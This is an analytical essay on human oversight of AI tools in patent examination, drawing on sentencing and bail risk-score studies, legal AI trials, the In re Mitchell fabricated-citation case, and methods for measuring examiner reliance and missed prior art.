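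A patent office can divide the work on each application between AI and an examiner, although it cannot leave half of its applications to AI alone. The tool could search millions of documents by meaning, while the examiner judges obviousness without seeing a recommendation. This would save search time and keep the AI from influencing the judgement that is hardest to check. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to generative AI, and a radiologist looking for a shadow does a more uniform task than a patent examiner.

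The main danger is giving the whole search to the tool, because then nobody is left to find D2 if the tool misses it. It would be better to divide the search by method, with the tool comparing texts while the examiner searches classification codes and tries other names for the lamp.

### Practice with known errors, and a second reviewer

Examiners might trust a tool more appropriately after seeing how it fails. In one training exercise, they could check mappings with known errors, including the false row about D1, and learn immediately afterwards which errors they missed. In another, they could be given a list without D2 and try to find the missing document, which is closer to the skill they need for noticing omissions.

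General instruction does not seem to be enough. The physicians in Pakistan accepted planted errors despite their training. Agarwal's radiologists read about the AI's accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and passed a comprehension test, but they still combined its evidence badly with their own. Neither programme fairly tested practice with feedback on known errors, which might work better. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from AI. Training might therefore need to show examiners their own error rate as well as the tool's. A yearly course would take each examiner about four hours, but the office would have to update the examples whenever it changed the model.

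A second reviewer costs much more, and the benefit depends on whether that person sees the first reviewer's decision. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, misses 40% of the false rows. If the two work independently, 16% get past both. If the second reviewer knows a colleague has approved the mapping, and so misses 80% of the false rows the first one missed, 32% get through. These figures are invented, and none of the experiments described here tested a second human reviewer, but Agarwal and colleagues used five separate specialist opinions as their standard for the same reason.

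In the lamp example, a colleague reading the finished rejection with D1 open beside it might notice the button. To find D2, the colleague would have to search without seeing the first examiner's queries or the tool's list. Repeating the full search would take another eight to ten hours, so the office might instead ask someone who knows lighting to spend 20 minutes suggesting search terms. The USPTO's supervisors, who already have to review every office action, are unlikely to have time for either.

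### Whether the friction is worth it

Examiners could reasonably object that most of these designs waste their time. They already work unpaid hours to meet their targets, and the tool will usually be right, so a compulsory pause or question will usually achieve nothing. Buçinca's results support this objection, since the forcing designs did not improve accuracy across all questions. When the AI was wrong, the designs made participants who enjoy demanding mental work significantly better at finding the best overall answer, but the improvement for other participants was too small to distinguish from chance.

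People also tend to dislike the designs that help them. Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted their system most did worse when it was wrong. Ghosh's participants thought looking for assumptions was less helpful than answering both kinds of question, although the combination worked no better. An office that chose a design by surveying its examiners could therefore easily pick a poor one. But it can't ignore their dislike, because examiners who resent a compulsory box will learn to fill it in without thinking.

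The best way to limit the time that extra steps take is to reserve them for selected cases. If an examiner handles 80 applications a year and a compulsory extra search takes half an hour, requiring it for every application would take 40 hours a year, as long as examining two applications. Requiring it for one application in five would take eight hours. *Adjust for Trust* offers some support for this approach, since its counter-arguments appeared only when the user's trust was high.

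Choosing which cases get the extra search is harder. If the office picks those where the tool reports low confidence, it will miss the errors the tool makes with high confidence. It could instead require the search whenever an examiner is about to allow a claim, because an applicant whose claim is allowed won't complain about a missed document. For the lamp, the examiner would have to try one more set of terms before granting the patent, but not before rejecting it over D1 and D3. Allowing a claim would then take more work, so some examiners might write a weak rejection to avoid the search unless the office gave them time for it. That time could also make examiners less likely to rely on the tool's mistakes, since *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking it is more worthwhile.

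The table compares the designs. "Evidence" refers to how well experiments support the predicted effects, most of which nobody has tested in patent examination.

| Design | Errors of commission | Errors of omission | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner searches before seeing the AI's results | May reduce them, but people often switch to bad advice anyway | Probably reduces them | Mixed for commission; little for omission |
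| Forced engagement | Can reduce them | Little effect unless the step requires another search | Moderate for commission, with mixed results for language models; none for omission |
| Explanation of the AI's answer | Can increase them, especially if the explanation sounds consistent | May increase them by making people less curious | Fairly strong for commission; weak for omission |
| Quoted passage for each feature | Reduces them if the examiner reads the passage | No direct help, and may discourage further searching | Moderate for commission; weak for omission |
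| Confidence score | Inconsistent, and may lead people to reject good advice | No direct help | Moderate evidence that a score alone does little |
| Blank row when the tool is unsure | Probably reduces them, except for confident errors | No direct help | Indirect, from radiology |
| Arguments on both sides, without a verdict | May reduce them | May help if the display states which features are missing | Weak |
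| Dividing tasks between examiner and tool | Reduces them where the examiner works without a suggestion | Increases them if only the tool searches | Moderate in radiology; exploratory elsewhere |
| Practice with known errors | May reduce them | May help if the exercises include missing documents | Very weak |
| Second reviewer | Reduces them if the reviewer works independently | Reduces them only if the reviewer searches separately | Very weak; rests mainly on reasoning |

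## What courts and legal practice show about human oversight

American courts began using automated advice well before patent offices did, and researchers have studied some of the results for years. Judges who received a risk score often disregarded it, sometimes for defensible reasons, and the scores did not clearly improve their decisions. Some lawyers who use language models have gotten into trouble by trusting them too much and filing made-up quotations, including some attributed to the patents they were arguing about.

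### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

A risk score ranks defendants by how likely they are to commit another crime. Most courts use a simple checklist that gives points for facts such as age, employment and past convictions. The total places the defendant in a risk category, and the judge decides how to use it.

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who had no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. The state wanted to divert the lowest-risk quarter of these defendants to probation or another lighter sentence. A probation officer or prosecutor filled in a worksheet and, if the total fell below a cut-off, ticked a box on the cover sheet to recommend an alternative punishment.

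*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed that recommendation in 44% of cases. This figure overstates the recommendation's influence, because judges would have diverted some of these defendants anyway. To isolate its effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off, who received the recommendation, with otherwise similar defendants just above it, who did not. Those just above the cut-off were six percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer.

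The researchers then compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the score's introduction. The share of eligible defendants who were locked up did not change, although the tool could only recommend leniency. Judges had given lighter sentences to defendants with a tick and harsher ones to those without one. They apparently took the missing tick as a warning, when it meant only that the defendant was not in the lowest-risk group. Similarly, an examiner could take the absence of a close document from a search list as evidence that none exists.

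A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet after its introduction people convicted of rape were five percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Several judges told the researchers that a low score protected them from blame if someone they had treated leniently reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac think this explanation fits best, though they could not test it directly. If they are right, advice can change a decision even when the decision-maker learns nothing from it, because they can cite it later to defend the decision. An examiner who allows a claim after running the compulsory AI search can cite that search in the same way.

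### Why the judges departed from the scores

The final version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports that the Virginia scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, contrary to their designers' hopes. An earlier version estimated that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point among the nonviolent offenders.

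Part of the reason was that the judges wanted something the score did not measure. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, while five or more earlier spells in adult custody added only nine. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider immature people less to blame, and these judges continued to do so. If they had followed every recommendation, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. The actual increase was four percentage points, so the judges' discretion prevented nearly three-quarters of the potential increase.

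These judges may have known that young defendants reoffend more often and still thought it wrong to lock them up for longer. Their departures from the score were therefore not necessarily errors in prediction.

Other departures are much harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, the gap between sentences for Black and white defendants grew, partly because Black defendants received higher risk scores on average. But judges were also more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. A high rate of departure therefore does not show that oversight is working. Full compliance is not clearly ideal either, since the published study's simulations suggest it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened young people's sentences.

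The judges also used the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that the judges did not find them useful. That would be understandable, since even under ideal conditions the researchers' own model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where a law requiring judges to consider scores for defendants awaiting trial changed bail decisions at first, but judges gradually returned to their old habits. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded from the two states that the effects of such tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

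Virginia's rules made the advice easy to ignore. Judges had to explain in writing any sentence outside the guidelines, but the tick only added a lighter sentence to the permitted options. A judge who ignored it and chose the usual prison term was still within the guidelines and did not have to explain the choice. Judges complied with the guidelines as a whole in about 80% of cases. The two rates measure different things, so the duty to explain may account for only some of the difference.

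### A randomised trial of bail advice

Researchers in the Virginia study had to infer the score's effect from a cut-off and a change of policy, but those in Dane County, Wisconsin, could run a randomised trial. They studied the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses a defendant's age and criminal record to rate three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. In about 1,900 cases, chance determined whether the judge received the PSA before choosing between releasing the defendant on a signed promise and requiring cash bail.

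The first analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), used preliminary data and found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This average may hide opposite effects, since there were signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women, whatever their risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

It is harder to tell whether the PSA made the decisions better. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but if a judge requires bail, nobody can observe whether the person would have behaved well without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the randomisation to solve this. The number of defendants who would behave well if released is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups because they were formed at random.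 The number of unnecessary bail orders in each group is that unknown number minus the number of people who were released and behaved well. Subtracting one group's total from the other's cancels the unknown number, so the difference in unnecessary bail orders can be estimated from the people who were released and behaved well.

The table shows the calculation with invented figures for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

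| | Judge alone | Judge with the PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Released, then misconduct | 140 | 145 | +5 |
| Released, no misconduct | 560 | 575 | +15 |
| Unnecessary bail orders | H − 560 | H − 575 | −15 |

In this example, the PSA causes five more mistaken releases and prevents 15 unnecessary bail orders, so the judge makes ten fewer mistakes. In the real trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy. They also found that the PSA alone would generally have done worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its advice. So a judge who deferred to it more would probably have made more mistakes.

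Adding up the two kinds of mistake treats them as equally bad, which many people would dispute. The 2020 analysis suggested that the PSA's recommendations were too severe unless a county considered missed court dates and new crimes sufficiently serious. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to compare a judge alone, a judge with the algorithm and the algorithm alone by the expected value of their decisions, which allows some mistakes to count as worse than others. The researchers had all the information available to the judges, including the police affidavits, which they analysed with generative AI. That makes it easier to tell whether a judge departed from the score because of something in the file.

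The Virginia and Dane County cases differ from the experiments in which radiologists and physicians followed wrong suggestions. The judges had long experience, their own views and other evidence, and they learned little from the scores. An examiner has much more reason to follow a claim-mapping tool that is correct on 98% of rows. The court studies show that an official with the final say may ignore weak advice, but they offer little reassurance that an official would catch the rare errors in advice that is nearly always good.

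### Law students with language models

Legal research and drafting are closer to an examiner's work than bail decisions are, because they involve reading documents and writing reasons. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which upper-level law students completed six realistic legal tasks. Depending on the task, the students worked without AI, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research product that bases its answers on documents it retrieves from a legal database.

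Both tools improved the quality of the students' work. In an earlier trial with GPT-4, Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Schwarcz had found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. In the 2025 trial, productivity, which combines quality and time, rose significantly in five of the six tasks, by about 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The gains were especially large for complex tasks such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint.

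Students with o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also handed in some invented material, while those with Vincent AI handed in about as much invented material as students without AI. This favours tools that work from retrieved sources, the kind patent offices plan to use. It is weaker evidence about how carefully the students checked. An invented citation reaches the finished work only if the tool produces it and the student misses it, so students with Vincent AI may have checked no more carefully but had fewer errors to catch. Unlike the researchers in the physician trials, these researchers did not plant errors, so their results cannot show whether the students checked more carefully or the tool made fewer errors.

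OpenAI has long since replaced o1-preview, and newer models would probably do better on the same tasks. The students also had no client, opponent or backlog. Students who finished early could use the time to check their work, but examiners may have to use any time a tool saves them on the next application.

*Judge AI*, a 2025 experiment by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, suggests one reason why officials and models may disagree even when neither has misread the file. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, and varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. No judge saw the model's answer, so the experiment does not show how they would have responded.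 But a judge who overruled such a model might be doing what the Virginia judges did for young defendants, and whether that is a correction or a lapse depends on one's view of a judge's role.

### In re Mitchell

The best-documented failure to check AI output in patent law involves a document much like a claim mapping. Magpul, a maker of firearms accessories, had sued a competitor, Mission First Tactical, over three patents. Before the trial, each side had to tell the court how it interpreted ten claim terms and cite support from the intrinsic record, which includes the patents and the applicant's correspondence with the patent office. The document covered two of the patents, both on ammunition magazines. Magpul's attorney, Brian Mitchell, used AI to collect the citations.

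According to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*, only two of the 22 citations to the patents' descriptions were real, and none of the 26 citations to the correspondence were. The citations in the *Joint Claim Construction Chart* (2025), filed on 2 April, could pass for genuine because each gives a column and line number, or the date and page of a letter, followed by a quotation in the right style.

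The quotations also supported Magpul remarkably well. One dispute was whether small prongs on a moving part of the magazine had to touch its guide rails all the time. Mission First Tactical said they did, and Magpul said they touched only now and then. In the chart, Magpul had supposedly told the patent office that the interaction "does not require continuous engagement". Genuine correspondence rarely matches a later dispute so closely. An examiner might likewise be suspicious if a tool's quotation from D1 repeated the lamp claim's wording on the disputed feature itself.

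Some of the errors were visible without opening the patent. One row of the chart quotes lines 35 to 38 of column 5 and another quotes lines 36 to 39, but the two quotations have almost nothing in common even though the lines overlap. The same moving part is number 60 in several quotations and number 16 in another. A reader who checked one row at a time could easily miss these errors, because each row looks fine alone.

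Mitchell told the judge that he had asked the AI to confirm that the quotations were verbatim and then to double-check its work, and that it did both. He then gave the results to a second AI system, which in his words "compounded the problem". In the *Joint Status Report* (2025), which he had signed ten days earlier, he admitted that he had not compared the citations with the source documents as thoroughly as he should have. Kline (2026) writes in *In re Mitchell* that the first tool also drafted the proposed claim constructions. In the status report, Mitchell maintained that the constructions rested on the real record and that only the citations were wrong.

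The second AI system was a poor substitute for a second reviewer. The earlier calculation about two human reviewers depended on their making different mistakes, but two language models may both accept the same false quotation because it is plausible. A text search of the patent for each quoted sentence could have been a much better check for this error, because it looks only for the exact words. A patent office could run this search on every row of a claim mapping before the examiner sees it. The search would catch an invented paragraph, but not the real paragraph of D1 that describes a button.

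Opposing counsel exposed the problem about two weeks after the filing by questioning the evidence for two of the terms. Mitchell then did the check he had skipped, reviewing the whole chart, and circulated a corrected version the next day. He also said he had taken on more work than he could manage alone, so lack of time may explain the skipped check as much as trust in the tool does.

Magpul hired other lawyers, and the court declined to impose sanctions. The USPTO, which licenses patent attorneys, disciplined Mitchell even though he had never appeared before it. Its final order of 27 July 2026, summarised in IP Update's *Hallucinated help*, approved a settlement in which Mitchell accepted a public reprimand and agreed that he had broken rules on competence, diligence, misrepresentation and conduct that harms the administration of justice. The order attributed the violations to his failure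 to appreciate AI's limitations and verify its output, and credited him with correcting the errors quickly and cooperating. *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order* (Nikolaidis, 2026) reports that the office posted the order on 27 August.

### Several signatures and no check

Mitchell's case is not unique, though the known cases are not enough to estimate how common such errors are. The USPTO's guidance on AI in the Federal Register (2024) had already noted that practitioners accepted the need for a person to verify AI output. In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, another patent dispute, Judge Choe-Groves recounts that the attorney himself told the court about multiple AI errors in a joint brief on what the claims meant. IP Ethics Law's *AI discipline* describes an earlier USPTO reprimand of a trademark lawyer who had cited cases from reporters his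 firm could not access. He did not correct the citations when his opponent pointed them out, and the settlement required him to take courses on AI.

*Lexos v. Overstock*, a patent case about computer cursors, shows that adding reviewers does not guarantee an adequate check. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas held that all five attorneys who had signed filings containing invented legal authority had broken the rule that signing a filing certifies a reasonable inquiry. An examining division of three, or an examiner with a supervisor, could also miss errors if each person assumes that another has read the source.

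In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, two federal judges explained how they had issued orders with serious errors that summer. An intern had used ChatGPT for one order, and a law clerk had used Perplexity for the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review, and both withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases noticed mistakes. These judges are the closest legal counterpart to an examiner who signs an AI-drafted office action. Their usual review might have caught the errors, but nothing prevented a draft from skipping it.

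In nearly all of these cases, an opponent with a reason to look for errors found them. Patent examination has no such opponent to catch a wrongly allowed claim.

### Whether oversight rules can make matters worse

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the obvious response to these failures, requiring a person to check the output, can do harm. He examined 41 policies calling for human oversight of government algorithms. Some forbid fully automated decisions, as the GDPR does with exceptions. Others stress that officials may overrule the algorithm, and still others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful".

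Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and add biases of their own. His second objection is that the policies let a government defend an unreliable algorithm it could not otherwise defend, by pointing to the person in charge. If that person cannot catch the algorithm's errors, the public faces all of its risks and gets a false assurance. The policies also shift blame from the people who bought and designed the system to the official who used it.

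He would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

The Virginia results partly support this argument, since judges overruled the score more often than they followed it, and crime did not fall. But the same discretion protected young defendants from most of the increase that the score would have caused. Someone who thinks that leniency was right will think the judges oversaw the algorithm rather well.

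In patent examination, Green's objection has more force against drafting tools than against search tools. Few people think it illegitimate for an office to search old documents by computer, and a search tool can help an examiner even if the examiner oversees it imperfectly. The USPTO's promise that the examiner remains the author of record is the kind of assurance Green criticises, because the metrics the office has announced do not include how many wrong suggestions examiners accept.

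### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the position of the person who signs the decision. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a complex automated system, she argues, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish draws attention to the automation, which had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at a critical moment.

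Mitchell does not fit this description well. He chose the tools, had the patents on his computer and could have compared the quotations with them in a day. He controlled the outcome, so it was reasonable to hold him responsible. An examiner has much less control because the office chooses the tool, requires its use and sets the hours. If D2 turns up in court years later, the examiner's name will be in the file, but the name of the person who decided that 20 hours were enough will not.

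Blame moved the other way in the Virginia rape cases, where judges used the algorithm to protect themselves, if their own account is right. Both effects can occur in the same office. Examiners may feel that a compulsory search protects them from criticism, while managers feel that the examiner's signature protects the office. Neither group then has a strong reason to find out how often the search fails.

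### Giving the person a defined job

In *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) agree that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without much thought. Lawmakers wrongly assume that people and machines will each contribute what they do best, when a combined system has weaknesses that neither has alone. But the three think the law can do better if lawmakers first state what the person is for. They identify nine roles, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. Drawing on experience in industries such as railways, nuclear power and medical devices, they argue that each role requires different training, information and authority.

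The table applies five of these roles to a patent examiner. The requirements in the last column are suggestions based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Role | What the examiner would do | What the office would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Correct errors | Notice the button in D1, or search for D2 | Source passages, knowledge of the field and time |
| Justify the decision | Explain why a designer would have used D3's timer | A draft that leaves the conclusion open |
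| Protect dignity | Listen to the inventor and answer the actual argument | Paid time for interviews |
| Take responsibility | Answer for the outcome | Power to reject the tool's output and request more hours |
| Slow the process down | Search again before allowing a claim | Credit for the extra search |

One examiner may not be able to fill all five roles. An output target rewards speed, which works against correcting errors and slowing the process down. If the office only makes the examiner responsible, by requiring a signature, it has created what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for the failures of a system they had little control over.

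Green could still reply that describing a job does not make anyone able to do it. An office might require examiners to find documents the AI missed, give them time and training, and discover that they rarely succeed. Crootof and her co-authors do not claim otherwise, and the two positions are compatible. An office can use their approach to work out what it should test, and follow Green by not relying on the examiner until it has the results.

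### What carries over to patents

Patent examination differs from a bail decision mainly in that the examiner can look up much of the answer. If a tool reports that the prior-art document D1 discloses a fixed delay, the examiner can open D1 and check whether it does, and a colleague, the applicant or an appeal board can confirm the finding. A judge has no such check when the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates a defendant as likely to commit a crime, and can only weigh one prediction against another, because the event lies in the future.

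The law also gives the examiner fewer good reasons to depart from correct advice. A judge may decide that a young defendant deserves mercy despite a high score, but an examiner may not grant the lamp patent because the inventor is young or has worked hard. If the tool correctly reports that D2 discloses every feature, and D2's description is good enough to build from, the claim is not new. On novelty, at least, examiners' departures should therefore be easier to judge than those of the Virginia judges. Departures on obviousness are harder to judge than those on novelty because nobody can look up the answer, but easier than those in sentencing because the applicant can contest the examiner's written argument.

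Searching for prior art is more like predicting crime than it first appears. An examiner who allows a claim is predicting that no prior art exists that would defeat it, and no document can confirm that. An empty list from the search tool is weak evidence that there is none, and the Virginia judges' response to the missing tick suggests how easily an official can give such evidence too much weight.

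The duty to give reasons follows the same division. Examiners must explain a rejection, which makes them state what they think D1 shows, but US examiners need not explain an allowance, just as a Virginia judge did not have to explain ignoring the tick. Even for rejections, the duty protects less than it did before drafting tools, when written reasons were some evidence that the official had thought the matter through, because somebody had to compose them. Mitchell's chart, for example, was full of written support, but he had not compared it properly with the patents.

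Judges and examiners also tend to hear about opposite kinds of mistakes. A judge hears about the defendant who was released and committed a crime, but never about the one who would have behaved well without bail. Judges in Virginia told the researchers that this made them cautious about releasing people. Examiners hear mostly about wrong rejections, which encourages them to grant patents.

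## How to test whether the examiner is really deciding

An examiner would sign the office action in the same way whether they had checked every row of a claim mapping or none. A computer log is only slightly more informative, because it can record that the examiner had D1 open for 90 seconds but not whether they noticed the button. In Taib and colleagues' breast-screening study, the readers' eyes settled on the images almost as often with AI as without it, but with AI they found far fewer of the cancers that it had missed.

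The override rate, the share of suggestions that an examiner changes, does not show whether the examiner changed the right ones. Suppose two examiners each review 1,000 suggestions, 20 of which are wrong. The first corrects exactly those 20. The second changes 20 correct suggestions and accepts all the wrong ones. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first examiner's finished work contains no errors and the second's contains 40. A low override rate could come from a good tool or an inattentive examiner. Requiring a minimum rate would not help, because examiners could meet it by changing correct suggestions.

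To separate these cases, an office needs to know which suggestions were wrong and what the examiner thought before seeing them.

### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that use this information. Both count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI was right.
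- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose the examiner overlooks "preset interval" and marks feature (c) as absent from D2, and the tool then points to the phrase. If the examiner changes the mark to present, the first measure rises. The second measure rises when the examiner has correctly marked (c) as absent from D1, the tool reports that it is present, and the examiner keeps the original mark.

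Both measures require the examiner to record a view before seeing the advice. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the tool corrected the examiner or only confirmed what they already thought. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the person and the tool initially agree for the same reason, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), which uses their measures, repeats that such cases provide no evidence of reliance. In patent work, this exclusion means the measures miss shared errors. If the examiner and the tool both mistake D1's "return to full brightness" for a delay, neither measure counts the case, and the false row still goes to the applicant.

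Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI.

| What participants saw | Switched when the AI was right | Held firm when the AI was wrong |
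|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| AI's answer with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group also kept its own answer in 70.4% of the cases where the AI was right (100 − 29.6). These participants kept their answers about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, which looks more like stubbornness than judgement. With the highlights, participants kept their answers in 61.1% of cases when the AI was right and 69.5% when it was wrong, so they were at least somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong.

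An office that tracked only one measure could easily choose a bad design. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to accept a correction than explanations based on features alone. But people who saw examples were less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score can hide the same problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could be due to chance, so there was no sign that explanations helped people catch errors.

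Ordinary casework also provides few chances to measure whether examiners keep a correct view when the tool contradicts it. If a tool gets 2% of its rows wrong and the examiner's first view is right on 90% of those, only 18 rows in 1,000 count towards relative self-reliance. At ten rows per application, collecting those 18 would take 100 applications. Someone would then have to establish the right answer for each row, which is feasible for novelty but often contentious for obviousness.

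### Planting known errors

An office can get more evidence from fewer cases by planting errors itself. In a seeded-error test, staff put wrong mappings into review copies, and examiners check them as they would any other mapping. The office withdraws the planted mappings before anything reaches an applicant. Because it knows where the errors are, it can count how many the examiners catch.

Suppose an examiner catches 15 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 75%. An examiner with a somewhat different true rate could have had the same result by luck. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of calculating this uncertainty, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 51% to 91%. At a true rate of 51%, an examiner would catch 15 or more errors only about 2.5% of the time, and at 91% they would catch 15 or fewer about as rarely.

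With this range, an office can tell a careful examiner from one who approves everything, but not a good examiner from an average one. A colleague who caught 12 of 20 might be just as careful. Catching 60 of 80 would narrow the interval to roughly 64% to 84%, but few offices could spare the time to test each examiner on 80 cases. The test therefore works better for comparing two screen designs across a large group of examiners than for ranking individuals.

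The detection rate also lets an office estimate how many errors get through in live work. If the tool makes one error in every five applications, as in the earlier example, examiners who catch 75% of them let through 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 errors per application, or one in every 20 applications. The ends of the interval give a range from one error in about ten applications to one in about 55.

Several choices could make the result too flattering:

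- **Frequency.** Twenty errors in 200 rows is an error rate of 10%, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Matching a live rate of 2% would take 1,000 rows.
- **Difficulty.** A citation to a paragraph that does not exist is much easier to catch than the row about D1's button. Errors that applicants have pointed out in real cases would make more realistic seeds.
- **False alarms.** An examiner who rejected every row would catch all 20 errors, so the office also has to count how many correct rows examiners change.

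Examiners should know that the office runs such tests, but not which mappings contain the errors. Knowing about the tests may make them more careful. That would be welcome in daily work, but the results would then not show how examiners perform in an office without tests.

Seeding can also test whether examiners catch the tool's omissions. The office could take an old application whose decisive document it already knows, remove that document from the tool's list, and see whether the examiner finds it by searching. This works only for documents that someone has already found.

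### Estimating what two searches missed

Comparing two independent searches can show roughly how many relevant documents both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. Suppose the model finds six relevant documents and the examiner, searching independently, finds five, including three that the model also found.

The examiner found three of the model's six documents, or half of them. If the examiner is equally good at finding the documents the model missed, their five documents are also half of all the relevant ones, which makes ten in total:

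estimated total = (6 × 5) / 3 = 10

Together they found eight different documents (6 + 5 − 3), so they probably missed two. The estimated recall is 60% for the model, 50% for the examiner and 80% for the two together.

The calculation fails if the examiner sees the model's list first, because they will then tend to pick documents from it and look for fewer of their own, which increases the overlap. In every case in the table, ten relevant documents exist and the examiner ends up with five.

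| Documents in common | Estimated total | Different documents found | Estimated number missed | Actual number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent searches) | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 (some influence) | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5 (examiner only picks from the list) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

As the examiner relies more on the AI's list, the searches miss more documents, but the estimate of missed documents falls to zero. An office could mistake agreement between its examiners and its tool for evidence of a complete search. An examiner who had already read the AI's results in the application file, as could happen in the ASAP! pilot, would be unsuitable for this test.

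Even separate searches may not be fully independent. The model and the examiner can both easily find documents written in familiar language, and both could miss D2 because of its unusual vocabulary. The results then overlap more than they would if the searches were independent, so the estimate of missed documents is too low. If the office deliberately uses two very different methods, the results can overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high.

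One application also provides too few documents for a reliable estimate. If the two searches had shared two documents instead of three, the estimated total would have been 15. The office would need to repeat the test on many applications, with someone judging each document's relevance without knowing who found it. Collecting the examiner's half of the data would take little extra work if examiners already searched before seeing the tool's list. But the test counts a document that defeats the claim the same as one that is only useful background, so even a small number of missed documents could include D2.

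### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers have a more direct way to look for missed documents, called elusion sampling. In a US lawsuit, each side may have to search huge collections of email for material to give the other, often using software to separate relevant documents from the rest. To check for missed documents, lawyers can draw a random sample from the discarded ones and count how many are relevant.

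Courts take elusion testing seriously. The law firm Sidley describes *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023), a patent dispute over a neck-worn cooling fan, in which the parties disagreed about whether the plaintiff had handed over all its relevant emails. A court-appointed special master worked with both sides on an order that required the plaintiff to redo part of its document production and carry out elusion testing.

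ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, a guide to checking the results of technology-assisted review (TAR), gives an example in which reviewers read a sample of 1,078 discarded documents and find three relevant ones. With 95% confidence, between 0.06% and 0.81% of all the discarded documents are relevant, or 60 to 810 documents. Recall is therefore between 83% and 99%, which may be good enough for a lawsuit in which thousands of emails are relevant and no single one decides the case.

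In a patent search, one document can decide the case. Suppose D2 is the only important document among a million that the search did not return. A random sample of 1,078 would have about a one in 930 chance of including it, and a reviewer would need to read 950,000 documents to have a 95% chance. *Difficulty of Recall Estimation* (Darrell, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for how many documents to review when estimating recall by random sampling, which is 400 divided by the share of documents that are relevant. That is 40,000 documents if 1% are relevant, but 400 million if one in a million is, or 400 times the size of the collection.

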